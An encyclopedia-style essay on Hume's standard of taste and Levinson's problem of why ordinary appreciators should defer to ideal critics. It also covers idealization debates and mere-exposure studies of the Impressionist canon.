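# Why Anyone Should Defer to Ideal Critics in Matters of Taste

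## What did Hume mean by a standard of taste, and who sets it?

In the philosophy of art, a standard of taste is a way of telling better judgments of art from worse ones. The idea owes much of its fame to the Scottish philosopher David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume held that a few people are well qualified to judge poems, paintings and speeches, and that their shared verdict is the standard for everyone. He called such a person a "true judge," though philosophers now often say "ideal critic." Everyone else is an ordinary appreciator, someone who enjoys art but lacks some of the ideal critic's traits. Much of the writing on Hume concerns whether ideal critics exist and how anyone could recognize them. In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson pressed the different question of why ordinary appreciators should care what ideal critics prefer.

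Hume wrote his essay on taste in a hurry, to fill out a book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn two essays from the planned book, on suicide and on the immortality of the soul, and his publisher told him that what remained was too thin to bind and sell. Over the next twenty years Hume made nearly two hundred corrections to the essay on taste, most of them to the punctuation, but never changed the argument. His haste may explain some of the problems in the essay that commentators still debate.

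### The puzzle

Hume starts with two thoughts that both seem right and that pull against each other.

One view is that liking is a feeling, and feelings cannot be false. An opinion about a matter of fact refers to something outside the mind, so if a thousand people hold a thousand different opinions about it, at most one of them is correct. But a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so people can feel differently about the same poem without anyone being mistaken. On this view, beauty is not a quality in the poem, and arguing about it makes as little sense as arguing over whether a dish is really sweet or really bitter.

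The other thought is that some comparisons are plainly wrong. Hume's example is a person who ranks John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, level with John Milton. That person might as well say that a molehill is as high as the peak of Tenerife. People cheerfully grant that all tastes are equal when two works are close in merit, Hume observes, and forget the principle the moment the works are far apart. (He gives a second pair, John Bunyan and the essayist Joseph Addison, and expects everyone to find it absurd to put Bunyan on Addison's level. Plenty of readers today would put Bunyan first. So the sense that a comparison is *plainly* wrong can itself belong to a period.)

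Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, reads Hume as trying to show that beauty can depend on feeling without being relative to each individual. Hume's stated goal is fairly modest, since he will be content to have proved that "the taste of all individuals is not upon an equal footing."

Hume uses an analogy to the senses to explain how one feeling can be better than another when neither is false. Nobody asks a man with a fever to judge flavors, or a man with jaundice to judge colors. Even if color exists only in the perceiver's mind, people call the color that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's "true" color. Hume thinks taste works the same way. Because of human nature, certain qualities in a work tend to please, and when they fail to please someone, the cause is usually a defect in that person or in the circumstances. The standard of taste is therefore the response of a sound perceiver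 in good conditions.

This carries a large assumption, namely that people are enough alike underneath for their sound responses to roughly agree.

### The test of time and the rules of art

Hume's evidence for that assumption is that some works last. Homer pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased Paris and London in Hume's day, despite every change of government, religion and language. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but the reputation fades once foreigners and later generations examine the poems. Hume even thinks that poetry lasts better than philosophy. Aristotle, Epicurus and Descartes each gave way to a successor, while Terence and Virgil kept their readers. Philosophers call this use of lasting reputation the *test of time*, and how good the evidence is is open to dispute.

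Critics can study works that last and draw general rules about what pleases. Hume calls these the rules of art, and he says they come from experience, not pure reasoning. Readers' feelings can therefore show that a rule is wrong. The Italian poet Ariosto mixes the serious with the comic and keeps interrupting his own stories, yet he pleases. Hume explains that Ariosto pleases through the clarity and inventiveness of his writing, in spite of those faults. If readers turned out to enjoy the supposed faults themselves, Hume would say that these had never been faults and that the rule was mistaken.

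### The five traits of a true judge

Hume says that the same qualities please everyone by nature, but that people disagree so much because most of them fall short of the sound condition in some way. A true judge has five traits: strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice.

Of these, Hume gives the most space to *delicate sentiment*, or delicacy, which he explains with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also approves, apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied, revealing an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. A person with delicate taste notices every ingredient, even those present in small amounts and mixed with others.

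Windsor points out that the key in the story proves there was iron in the wine, but not that a taste of iron makes wine worse. A critic of art has to get both parts right, and Windsor thinks the rules of art provide evidence for the second. His example is Caravaggio's painting *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which one disciple's outstretched hand is too large for its distance from the viewer. If two people argue about the painting and both accept a rule about natural proportion in Italian baroque painting, the one who didn't notice the hand's size has to admit to having missed a flaw. Such a rule is only evidence, and wouldn't show a flaw in a cubist painting, but a critic who wins many such arguments has a fair claim to the more delicate taste.

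*Practice* matters because first impressions are confused. Hume describes a "flutter or hurry of thought" on a first reading, when the reader can't tell the parts of a piece apart and can say at most that the whole is good or bad. On later readings the reader notices the separate merits, and some showy kinds of beauty that pleased at first start to become tiresome.

*Comparison* supplies a sense of scale. The crudest painting has some brightness of color and some likeness to its subject, and a person who has never seen anything better may admire it enormously. (Hume's example of such a person is "a peasant or Indian," which does not say much for his own freedom from prejudice.)

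Hume's *freedom from prejudice* is closer to taking up the right point of view than to having none. An orator speaks to a particular audience and has to work with its interests and opinions. Critics from another country or century must imagine being in that audience, or they will wrongly think the speech badly judged. A critic who is the author's friend or enemy must also set that friendship or hostility aside.

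*Strong sense* is the ability to reason about a work. A reader needs it to see how the parts of a long poem fit together, and to notice when a character's reasoning in a tragedy does not suit the character's situation. Judging a work by its purpose also takes sense, since history aims to instruct, oratory to persuade and poetry to please.

These five characteristics differ in kind. Windsor, following the Hume scholar Peter Jones, notes that practice and comparison are procedures for improving taste. Strong sense and freedom from prejudice are general virtues of the mind, as useful to a juror as to a critic. Only delicacy belongs to taste itself. An ideal critic therefore differs from an ordinary appreciator partly in the time spent on practice and comparison, and an ordinary appreciator could close some of that gap.

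Hume's list of a true judge's qualities may not suit every art. Víctor Durà-Vilà has argued that a true judge sometimes also needs courage to champion a work against the prejudices of the day. Windsor adds that intoxicated listeners may be best placed to appreciate certain kinds of dance music.

### The joint verdict

Hume concludes that the joint verdict of people with all five traits "is the true standard of taste and beauty," so no single critic sets the standard, however gifted. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the standard is the consensus of qualified judges from many periods and cultures, not just a panel of current reviewers.

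That brings the joint verdict close to the test of time. But the test of time only picks out old works that people in general have gone on admiring, so it cannot rate a novel that came out last month. The rules of art can be applied to the new novel, but only to one merit or flaw at a time. A true judge can take in the whole book, weigh its merits against its flaws and compare it with others of its kind. Windsor thinks this is why Hume settled on judges as his standard even though he needed the rules to identify them.

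Commentators disagree about whether Hume's true judges are real people. James Shelley and Timothy Costelloe take them to be perfect evaluators who never differ, while Paul Guyer, Stephanie Ross and others dispute this. Hume's wording seems to favor real people. He calls true judges rare, asks where they "are to be found," and replies that whether a given person has good sense and a delicate imagination is a question of fact, to be argued over like any other. The disagreement matters in practice because readers can get recommendations only from real critics, who can be wrong.

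### Differences that are nobody's fault

Even people with no defect of taste disagree about some things, and Hume calls this disagreement blameless. Some of it comes from age, since a reader's favorite may be the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Some comes from temperament. Hume writes that "we choose our favourite author as we do our friend," by likeness of character, so readers differ over whether they prefer the sublime or mockery, and concise or rich prose.

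Culture is a third source of differences in taste. Readers more easily enjoy works that depict manners like their own, and it took Hume's contemporaries some effort to accept ancient princesses who fetch water from the spring. Hume says French and English audiences did not enjoy Terence's comedy *Andria* because the woman at the center of the plot never appears on stage.

Hume limits this tolerance. A critic who approves of only one style and condemns all the others is making an error, whatever his temperament. Hume also considers it a real flaw for a work to present vice without any sign of disapproval, and he finds this flaw even in Homer.

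It is not obvious how blameless differences fit with a *joint* verdict. On the natural reading, the standard consists in agreement, so there is no standard where judges differ blamelessly. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (Kim 2024, *British Journal of Aesthetics*) argues instead that the joint verdict is the standard because the judges' verdicts encompass blameless differences, not because they converge. A young critic who loves Ovid and an older one who loves Horace would then both contribute to the standard, which would look more like a range of sound responses than a ranked list.

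This reading has the advantage of giving Hume a reason to ask for several judges, since one would be enough if all true judges felt the same way about everything. But Hume also says that "we seek in vain for a standard" to reconcile blameless disagreements, which seems to put them outside the standard altogether. The reading and the remark may be compatible, since a group of critics could rule out ranking Ogilby equal to Milton and still leave Ovid and Horace unranked. Either way, disagreeing with a particular critic does not by itself show that an ordinary appreciator has defective taste, since the disagreement might be due to a difference in age.

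### Pleasure and value

Philosophers today discuss these matters in terms of *aesthetic value*, which is roughly a thing's worth as something to appreciate, as opposed to its price or usefulness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), the most widely held account is *aesthetic hedonism*, the view that a work's aesthetic value is its power to give pleasure when properly experienced. The word "properly" is needed because people who misunderstand a work can enjoy it more than it deserves.

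Novels such as Toni Morrison's *Beloved* are a problem for this view, since horror and despair are a large part of what they offer. *Aesthetic experientialism* is the broader view that aesthetic value lies in experiences worth having for their own sake, pleasant or not.

Both views have to say whose experience counts. Van der Berg explains in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* that the popular answer, due largely to Levinson and Mary Mothersill, is that the joint verdict Hume's true judges *would* reach determines how good a work is. On that account, the judges not only detect value but also settle, through their responses, what has it. Scholars disagree about whether Hume himself was a hedonist of this kind.

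### Three kinds of deference

Deferring to ideal critics means letting their verdicts guide you. Those verdicts could guide at least three things: what you believe is good, what you choose to read or see, and what you try to learn to like. Someone who has never opened *Paradise Lost* might believe it is a great poem because good critics say so. She might choose it over another book for the same reason. Or she might read it with a critic's notes beside her, hoping to come to love what the critic loves.

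A reader can defer to critics in what she believes about books or in what she chooses to read, without doing both. She could believe the critics completely and go on reading thrillers, or she could pick her books from reviews and form no opinion of a book until she had finished it.

They also face different objections. Few people object to choosing a film on a friend's recommendation, but believing that the film is excellent before seeing it is more contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* calls the view that people cannot legitimately form aesthetic judgments by deferring to others "pessimism". Learning to like the film is the most demanding, since it means changing one's own responses.

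Hume's essay describes changes in both belief and liking. He imagines a bad critic who accepts a rule of art, feels its force in familiar examples, and then has to admit that it also applies to a work where he had felt nothing. The critic must conclude "that the fault lies in himself," which changes his belief, though perhaps not yet his feelings. Elsewhere Hume describes a change in liking, remarking that many people perceive beauty only faintly when left alone but can relish a fine stroke once someone points it out. Windsor cautions that pointing it out will not help a person whose imagination is not delicate enough to feel that the stroke is fine.

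Hume was sure that all mankind would agree in valuing the true judge's character. But this agreement doesn't give anyone a reason to defer to the judge, since people can agree that a man has an excellent palate and still see no reason to change what they drink. Some critics have accused Hume of circularity, for defining good art by the approval of true judges and true judges by their approval of good art. Even if that charge fails, as Windsor argues, the question of why anyone should defer to such judges remains.

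## What is the "real problem" with ideal critics?

Levinson set out his challenge in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), and he meant it to apply even if ideal critics exist and people can find them.

Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, illustrates the question with two characters. Oliver has fairly ordinary tastes. He loves Proust, the painter Giorgio Morandi and the band Radiohead, is lukewarm about Mozart and Monet, and dislikes Celine Dion. He meets Oscar, an ideal critic, who tells him that perfecting his sensibility would give him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Levinson asks why Oliver should agree at all, whereas Riggle is mainly interested in what Oliver might lose by agreeing.

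Applied to Oliver, the challenge goes like this:

1. Oliver already has a set of works that please him.
2. Ideal critics take pleasure in a different set. The two sets may overlap, but much of what Oliver loves leaves Oscar cold, and the reverse.
3. Exchanging one set for the other would cost Oliver effort, including a good many evenings with works he does not yet enjoy.
4. Oliver has no reason to make a costly exchange unless he has some ground for preferring what he would get.
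5. That Oscar and his peers enjoy the other set is a fact about them, and does not by itself give Oliver such a ground.

So Oliver needs some further reason to make the exchange.

There may still be an excellent reason to defer to ideal critics. Levinson, who sides with Hume, thinks there is one, but Hume's description of the true judge does not obviously provide it.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. The first step picks out the hard case, since a reader bored with her books already has a reason to try someone else's. The effort of changing tastes, which the third step raises, matters less than it might seem. Even if Oliver could swap tastes by taking a pill, he would still want to know why he should, although he needs a better reason if the change takes a lot of effort.

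Oliver would have an easy answer if ideal critics enjoyed art more than other people do. McGorrigan (2015), in *Objective Aesthetic Values in Art*, points out that the idea of an ideal critic doesn't guarantee this. She enjoys good art more than bad art, but she may hardly enjoy most of the works she comes across. Someone in less than ideal circumstances might get more enjoyment overall, so McGorrigan asks what makes the ideal circumstances ideal.

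### Izeal critics

Levinson argued that agreement among ideal critics is not enough to justify deferring to them, because other groups could agree just as closely. He imagined "izeal" critics, who share an arbitrary set of circumstances that differs from the ideal set. Suppose, for instance, that they are all left-handed, shy and raised by the sea, that they find some works beautiful and others not, and that they agree among themselves as closely as Hume's judges do. They could then issue a joint verdict, and a philosopher could define "izeal value" as whatever earns their approval.

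Nobody would rearrange a bookshelf on that account. Yet the izeal critics have everything that agreement alone could give them.

An outsider can learn something from agreement within a group. Left-handed people agree that ordinary scissors are awkward, and they are right about how those scissors suit left-handed people. Similarly, a joint verdict from izeal critics is good evidence of what pleases shy left-handers from the coast, and a joint verdict from ideal critics is good evidence of what pleases ideal critics. Whichever group he consults, Oliver learns what he would probably enjoy if he were a member of it. He doesn't yet have a reason to become that kind of person, or to read as if he already were.

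The word "ideal" can hide this because it sounds like praise, and so do Hume's names for the five traits, since nobody wants weak sense or coarse sentiment. In plainer terms, these critics notice small details, reason well about how a work fits together, have seen a lot of art, and can take up the point of view a work requires. Oliver can then ask why each trait should matter to him.

Delicacy and strong sense help a reader find out what is in a poem, while left-handedness does not. Most attempts to solve the problem build on this difference between Hume's critics and the izeal ones. But the difference doesn't explain why critics who notice more would also like better things. Sancho's kinsmen noticed the leather and iron in the wine, but the other drinkers, who missed them, presumably enjoyed it more.

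One can identify izeal critics without circularity by checking which hand they write with, but this still gives them no authority over Oliver.

### Is this Hume's problem?

Hume wanted a standard that could settle disputes about taste. A standard can do that without being a model for how anyone should live, just as a court can decide who owns a field without giving either party a reason to farm it. Someone could accept that Milton is better than Ogilby and still go home and read Ogilby without contradicting the standard.

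In *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2013) stresses that Hume never presents the true judge as the aesthetic ideal, the kind of person one should try to be in one's aesthetic life. Riggle explains that Levinson extended Hume's view to make this claim, and sees some reason to think that Hume would have favored a very different ideal. On this account, the real problem is mainly one for Hume's modern followers, who ask more of the true judge than Hume did.

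That seems right about the full problem, in which Oliver has to consider exchanging a whole set of favorites, but a smaller version does belong to Hume. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, if a critic who calls a piece of music beautiful only means that it pleased her, she has said nothing about its capacity to please anyone else, and so has not recommended it. Hume wants verdicts to do more. He writes that someone who calls another person's conduct vicious "speaks another language" from that of private feeling, and expects the whole audience to concur. Judgments of beauty also require a point of view that other people can share. If a critic expects her audience to agree, the audience can fairly ask what justifies that expectation.

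Hume replies briefly in his essay on taste that a delicate taste "must always be a desirable quality," because it is the source of the finest and most innocent enjoyments. This is a reason to want delicate taste, but it doesn't explain why a person without it should follow a person who has it.

Jeffrey Wieand, who had earlier written on what he called Hume's two standards of taste, replied to Levinson's paper the following year in *Hume's Real Problem* (2003). Levinson stood by the problem in *The Real Problem Sustained*, which came directly after Wieand's reply in the same issue of the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*. The exchange takes up five pages.

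### Detecting value and making it

How Oliver should regard Oscar's verdicts depends on what kind of standard ideal critics are. The philosopher Peter Railton has compared Hume's judges to clocks, which helps distinguish two possibilities.

On a *detecting* view, ideal critics are like a few very good clocks that a town uses to set all the others. These clocks are a standard in the sense that anyone can check another clock against them, but they don't make it noon, which would arrive even if they all stopped. Similarly, the critics' agreement is excellent evidence of a value that the work has whether or not they ever respond to it.

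On a *constituting* view, the critics' responses make the work good. Similarly, if noon were simply the moment when the best clocks all showed twelve, there would be no further fact about the time that could make those clocks wrong.

On the popular account, the judges' verdict "determines" how good a work is. Riggle points out that "determines" could mean either of these, and says that Levinson prefers the detecting version.

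Hume's writing supports both views. The wine story suggests that taste detects something in the object, because the key was in the cask whoever did the tasting. But in his moral philosophy, Hume calls taste a "productive faculty" that gilds or stains objects with colors borrowed from inner feeling, and on the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading the feeling *is* the beauty. The scholar James Grant notes that Hume's early *Treatise of Human Nature* sometimes treats beauty as a quality in the object, distinct from the pleasure it causes, but according to the encyclopedia, Hume did not repeat this later.

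McGorrigan defends a position in between. He holds that a critic in ideal circumstances detects aesthetic value, and that the properties she responds to are in the work whether or not anyone notices them. But he thinks those properties count as valuable only because they give such critics experiences worth having. Similarly, what is in a lentil doesn't depend on anyone eating it, but lentils would not count as nutritious if they did nothing for the people who ate them.

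If critics detect value, Oliver has a straightforward reason to *believe* them, much as he has reason to believe a good clock. But he may have no reason to act on what they tell him unless he has some use for the value they detect. And if critics are only instruments, philosophers might be able to leave them out of the theory. According to *Hume's Aesthetic Standard* (2012), Noël Carroll thinks the ideal critic is redundant in this way.

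Suppose that ideal critics constitute value, so that "good" just means "such that ideal critics would approve of it." Then Oliver should certainly believe that what they would approve of is good. But he should also believe that what izeal critics would approve of is izeal-good, and he doesn't care about that. The definition settles what to call the works, but not why he should want good ones. A defender of this view therefore has to explain why ideal critics' responses constitute value and izeal critics' responses don't.

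### Why idealize?

In a 2005 paper, *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch put a general form of that question to theories that explain some kind of value by people's responses to things. A subjectivist about well-being, for example, holds that things are good for a person because she wants them. Enoch remarks in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that philosophers who favor such theories rarely count all of our actual responses. They privilege some, typically the ones a person would have if she were better informed. Enoch wanted to know what entitles them to do this.

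He starts from a case where idealizing clearly makes sense. Someone who wants to know the time by looking at a watch has good reason to charge its battery and have its mechanism cleaned. These steps help because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading instead determined the time, any reading would be correct, and a flat battery would not be a defect. So the natural reason for improving an instrument applies only when the instrument detects something independent of it.

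Practice and freedom from prejudice help critics detect beauty, if detecting it is what critics do. This explanation of why we should want critics with these traits fails if critics' responses create beauty, so a defender of ideal critics would need another.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) reviews the other defenses that Enoch considered. One is that idealized theories give the right answers about particular cases. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it isn't enough, because many theories could be made to fit the same cases. Another appeals to ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they assume, perhaps unknowingly, that a clearer view helps them track a value that is already there.

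Enoch objects less to philosophers who admit that they are replacing the ordinary idea of value with a revised one. This is a large concession, since Sobel observes that several leading defenders of idealized theories had always described their project this way. Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons*, also considers this approach and supports it by analogy with color. Even if colors depend on how things look to perceivers, a theory of color can still specify which perceivers and conditions count.

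Hume used the same analogy when he compared sound taste to a healthy eye seeing colors in daylight. But the case for deferring is weaker for taste than for color. The great majority of people have sound color vision, so treating their responses as the standard suits nearly everyone's purposes. True judges are rare by Hume's own account, so most people would be deferring to a small minority unlike themselves.

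Sobel's own reply to Enoch, which doesn't depend on revising anything, is to ask how one would carefully test which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same flavor every time. These precautions give her a more accurate impression of what eating each flavor is like, without presupposing that some flavor is best for her independently of her liking it. So there can be a good reason to idealize a response even when that response determines what is best.

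A woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are badly matched and that the marriage would make her miserable. Sobel says that in a sense she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would actually have. Only a desire formed with an accurate understanding of a thing is really a desire for the thing as it is. This gives subjectivists a reason, from within their own view, to privilege informed desires.

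Sobel was writing about well-being, but his argument is a good defense of some of Hume's traits. A reader who misses the irony in a novel, or resents its author, is responding to a partly imaginary book. Delicacy, strong sense and freedom from prejudice help a reader respond to the work as it is, while being left-handed doesn't. So even someone who holds the constituting view has a principled way to rank Oscar above an izeal critic.

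It is less clear that Sobel's argument gives Oscar any authority over Oliver. The ice cream test shows what the taster likes best, and the idealized person in Sobel's theory is always a better-informed version of the same person. Even if Oscar has the cleanest palate in the world, his favorite flavor need not be Oliver's. Inferring Oliver's responses from Oscar's requires Hume's further assumption that people are alike enough underneath that Oliver, once he understands the work, will respond as Oscar does.

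Practice and comparison raise another difficulty because they may change a person's taste as well as inform it. Twenty years of tasting may leave you with a different palate, whereas rinsing your mouth does not. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be, and the difference seems to matter here. If Oliver merely understood Mozart better, his response would show him something about what he himself would like. But if he were thoroughly remade, it might show only what his replacement would like.

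Experience can also make some later experiences impossible. Sobel concedes that it is hard to see how anyone could have an accurate impression of all her possible first kisses, because after a few she can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anybody. A critic who has read two thousand detective novels has similar trouble experiencing the pleasures of reading a first one.

Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reply, as his title, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, shows. But the real problem remains regardless of which of them is right. Although Sobel's argument can explain why well-informed responses matter more than ignorant ones, it can't by itself explain why one person's well-informed responses should matter to someone else.

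### What an answer has to do

A solution to Levinson's problem has to *single out* ideal critics, so a proposed reason fails if it works equally well for izeal critics. "They all agree" and "they have devoted their lives to it" both fail, because izeal critics could agree and be just as devoted. Levinson's own solution, very roughly, is that ideal critics are the people best able to appreciate works that many cultures have admired for a long time.

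A theory that singles out ideal critics may not be enough for Oliver, who has to decide whether to listen to the man in front of him. In *Contemplating Art* (2014), a discussion by Levinson, Giombini and colleagues, Michele Di Monte objects that Levinson has not explained how anyone could verify that a person has appreciated a great work fully enough to qualify as an ideal critic. Di Monte asks whether this would take an ideal critic of ideal critics, and whether the grounds would be accessible to people who aren't ideal critics. If Oliver can't tell Oscar from a confident impostor, he may have a reason to follow ideal critics but no way to act on it.

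An answer also has to apply to the particular person being asked to defer. Humanity might be better off with Oscar's taste even if Oliver would not be. Railton held that an account of what is good for someone should not be "intolerably alienating," meaning it has to connect with what that person could come to care about. Sobel thinks this leaves plenty of room for advice. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own likes, including ones the child hasn't discovered. Travelers ask local people where to eat for similar reasons, but Sobel adds that they ask people they expect to be relevantly like themselves. Oliver would need some evidence that Oscar is like him in the relevant way, and he might doubt it because they already disagree about so much.

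Finally, an answer should *make clear which form of deference it supports*. When McGorrigan states the real problem, he asks both why people should strive to be in ideal circumstances and why they should trust the judgments of those who are. An argument can support the trust without supporting the striving. Evidence that Oscar is a reliable detector of value supports believing him. If Oliver was going to a concert anyway, it might also support choosing the Mozart Oscar recommends over some other Mozart. To show that Oliver should spend a year learning to love Mozart, we would also have to show that he is capable of it and that the result would be worth the year to him.

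## Do works that last show that ideal critics have richer experiences to offer?

Levinson's own answer to Oliver starts from works of art and only then gets to critics. As McGorrigan sets it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some works have appealed widely within a culture, in other cultures and over a long time. These are masterworks.
2. The best explanation is that they have an unusual power to give human beings rewarding experiences.
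3. Ideal critics are the people who have whatever it takes to appreciate masterworks fully.
4. Someone who responds to this power in old works can also recognize it in works that time has not yet tested.
5. So the preferences of ideal critics point ordinary appreciators toward experiences more worth having than the ones they would otherwise find.

If the argument works, Oliver has a reason to listen to Oscar even if he doesn't admire Oscar or want to be like him. He only has to want better experiences than he is getting. He has no such reason to listen to izeal critics, because being shy and left-handed doesn't help anyone appreciate Homer.

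The argument also changes what makes someone an ideal critic. Hume defines a true judge by five traits, including delicacy and practice. Levinson thinks such traits matter because they help people appreciate masterworks, so he could drop any trait that turned out to make no difference.

According to McGorrigan, Levinson assumes only that people admire masterworks, which anyone can check, and then infers that the works are good because this would explain the admiration. He therefore doesn't assume from the start that they are good, though he might seem to. His argument depends heavily on whether something else could explain the admiration.

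### *King Lear* in Japan

McGorrigan's example of a masterwork is *King Lear*. People have read and performed the play for four hundred years, and in 1985 Akira Kurosawa's acclaimed film *Ran* moved the story to Japan, where an aging warlord hands over power to his three sons. An English audience might love *Lear* out of national pride, or because they studied it at school. A Japanese audience watching a film about samurai is much less likely to have those reasons. As more kinds of audience come to love the play, local explanations of its appeal become less plausible, and the most likely remaining explanation is that it offers something most people can find rewarding.

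*Ran* is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Kurosawa kept much of the plot but none of the verse. The film suggests that the story has wide appeal, but it provides little evidence about the poetry, which may be what critics like Oscar value most.

English audiences haven't always admired the same *King Lear*, either. From 1681 until the 1830s, theaters mostly performed Nahum Tate's version, in which Cordelia survives and marries Edgar. Robson argues in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* that a work passes the test only if suitable critics in many different periods have judged it excellent and interpreted it in substantially the same way. Shakespeare's *Lear* surely still passes, because the text stayed in print throughout and critics went on praising it, but a good part of the play's success on stage belongs to Tate's version.

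### What is left for critics to do?

If we can identify masterworks by the test of time, Oliver could get a list of them and start reading, and it is not obvious why he would need Oscar. Noël Carroll objects on these grounds that ideal critics are redundant.

Levinson can reply that the list leaves out new work, which the test of time can't rate. Suppose Oliver is wondering whether to read a new six-hundred-page novel on which the reviews disagree. According to McGorrigan, this is where Levinson makes the critics' responses the standard. Oscar has read *Lear* and *Middlemarch* several times and knows what it is like to get more from a book on each reading. If the new novel has some of the features that make those works rewarding, he should be able to feel their effect now, without having to predict what readers will think in 2150.

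The reply answers Carroll only if being good at appreciating old works makes people good at recognizing good new ones. This is an empirical claim, and many historical cases cast doubt on it. Samuel Johnson wrote in 1765 that the only test for works like Shakespeare's was "length of duration and continuance of esteem." Eleven years later he cited *Tristram Shandy*, which readers still enjoy, as an odd book that had not lasted.

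The Impressionist painters are a more elaborate case. Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, tells how Caillebotte, a rich young painter, bought pictures from friends such as Monet, Renoir and Degas when others thought many of them unsellable. When he died in 1894, he left the collection to the French state. Jean-Léon Gérôme, one of the most influential painters in Paris, reportedly said that for the state to accept such filth would be "a blot on morality." After years of haggling, France took 38 of the works and turned down the rest.

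Few people in Paris can have had more practice and comparison than Gérôme. A defender of Levinson could say that Gérôme lacked freedom from prejudice, and he probably did, since the Impressionists were his rivals. But a Parisian Oliver in 1894 would have struggled to tell which expert was prejudiced. Hume's requirement of a *joint* verdict would not have helped Oliver much, because the official art world largely sided with Gérôme.

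A few cases can't settle how reliable critics are in general. A better test would compare the new novels that well-qualified critics praised in 1925 with the ones ordinary readers bought that year, to see which have lasted better. But critics also write syllabuses and choose which books go into classic series. If the novels they praised have lasted better, this might show that they recognized lasting value, or that works last when critics keep them in front of people.

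### Do works last because they are familiar?

The *mere exposure effect* is psychologists' finding that people often come to like things more just from encountering them repeatedly, even when they don't remember the encounters. Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, suspected that this effect helps keep famous paintings famous.

He took 66 pictures from Caillebotte's collection and matched each with another by the same artist that was similar in style, date and type of subject. To estimate how often people had probably seen each one, he and an assistant spent 20 months looking for reproductions in Cornell's libraries. They found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures, in 980 books. Some pictures appeared only twice, while Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times.

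Cutting then showed 166 undergraduates each pair for about eight seconds and asked which picture they liked better. They chose the more often reproduced one 59 percent of the time, although they recognized fewer than 3 percent of the pictures. With smaller sets of the pairs, 19 faculty members and graduate students chose the more reproduced picture 57 percent of the time, and 112 students in a later class did so 58 percent of the time. Neither how complex a picture looked nor how typically Impressionist it seemed explained the preference.

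These results alone don't show that exposure caused the students' preferences. Perhaps authors reproduce the better pictures more often, and students can see that they are better. Several of Cutting's colleagues suggested this, but he replies, "I don't believe this for a moment." One of his reasons is that 63 schoolchildren aged six to nine showed almost no preference, choosing the more reproduced picture 51 percent of the time. Cutting would expect this because children have seen few Impressionist paintings, but Hume would expect it too, because they have also had little practice in judging and comparing paintings.

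The comparison among the undergraduates is harder for Hume to explain. Students who had taken a course in art history chose the more reproduced picture 59 percent of the time, and so did students who had never taken one. Visiting museums made no real difference either. If the students were detecting quality, the ones with more practice should have been better at it. (Fewer than thirty of them had taken a course, so a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed.)

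Cutting's best evidence comes from an experiment in which he changed the exposure himself. At the start of 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed students a few Impressionist pictures for about two seconds each. Over the term, they saw the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. He then asked 116 of them to choose between the pictures in 51 pairs. They chose the more reproduced picture 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the same pairs in the original group. So about eight seconds of viewing, spread over a term, was enough to remove the more reproduced picture's advantage.

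This is a problem for anyone who uses a canon, the set of works that a culture holds in high esteem, to make fine rankings, but it is less damaging to Levinson. Because Cutting matched the pictures so closely, his viewers were mostly choosing between one good Renoir and another. Hume already allowed that the equality of tastes is plausible when two works are close in merit. The experiments don't show that people would prefer a hotel-lobby seascape to either Renoir after glimpsing it four times. Cutting also acknowledges that the experiments don't rule out that people respond to both quality and familiarity, although he prefers the simpler account.

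Cutting himself concludes only that exposure helps to *maintain* a canon. He assumes that the works in it deserve to be there, but thinks that many works outside it are equally worthy and that historical accident decided much of the selection. Levinson could accept this and still say that masterworks are unusually rewarding. But his conclusion would be harder to defend, because Oliver's present favorites might be among the equally worthy works left out by accident.

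The study also tested Caillebotte's own taste. The undergraduates chose pictures from his collection 47.5 percent of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. He seems to have been very good at choosing painters, but the students' preferences a century later suggest he was no better than anyone else at choosing among each painter's pictures.

Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tested whether exposure works the same way on bad paintings. They repeatedly showed people landscapes by the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing scenes sold very well but whom critics despised. People liked the Kinkades less after repeated exposure, but their liking for the Millais paintings did not fall. Matthew Kieran, one of the team, went further in a University of Leeds announcement, *Does increased exposure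 to a piece of art make us like it more?*, saying that people liked the Millais paintings *more*.

Even without the stronger claim about Millais, the drop in liking for Kinkade shows that exposure doesn't always make people like a work more. This fits Hume's remark that some showy kinds of beauty please at first and then become tiresome. If people tend to tire of bad work, a work that has survived centuries of repetition probably has some merit.

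However, the experiment does not prove that quality made the difference, because Millais and Kinkade differ in many ways besides merit. Cutting mentions a 1972 experiment in which exposure made people like abstract paintings more if their first response was favorable and less if it was not. Viewers who found Kinkade's paintings slightly sickly at first may have found them sicklier with each viewing.

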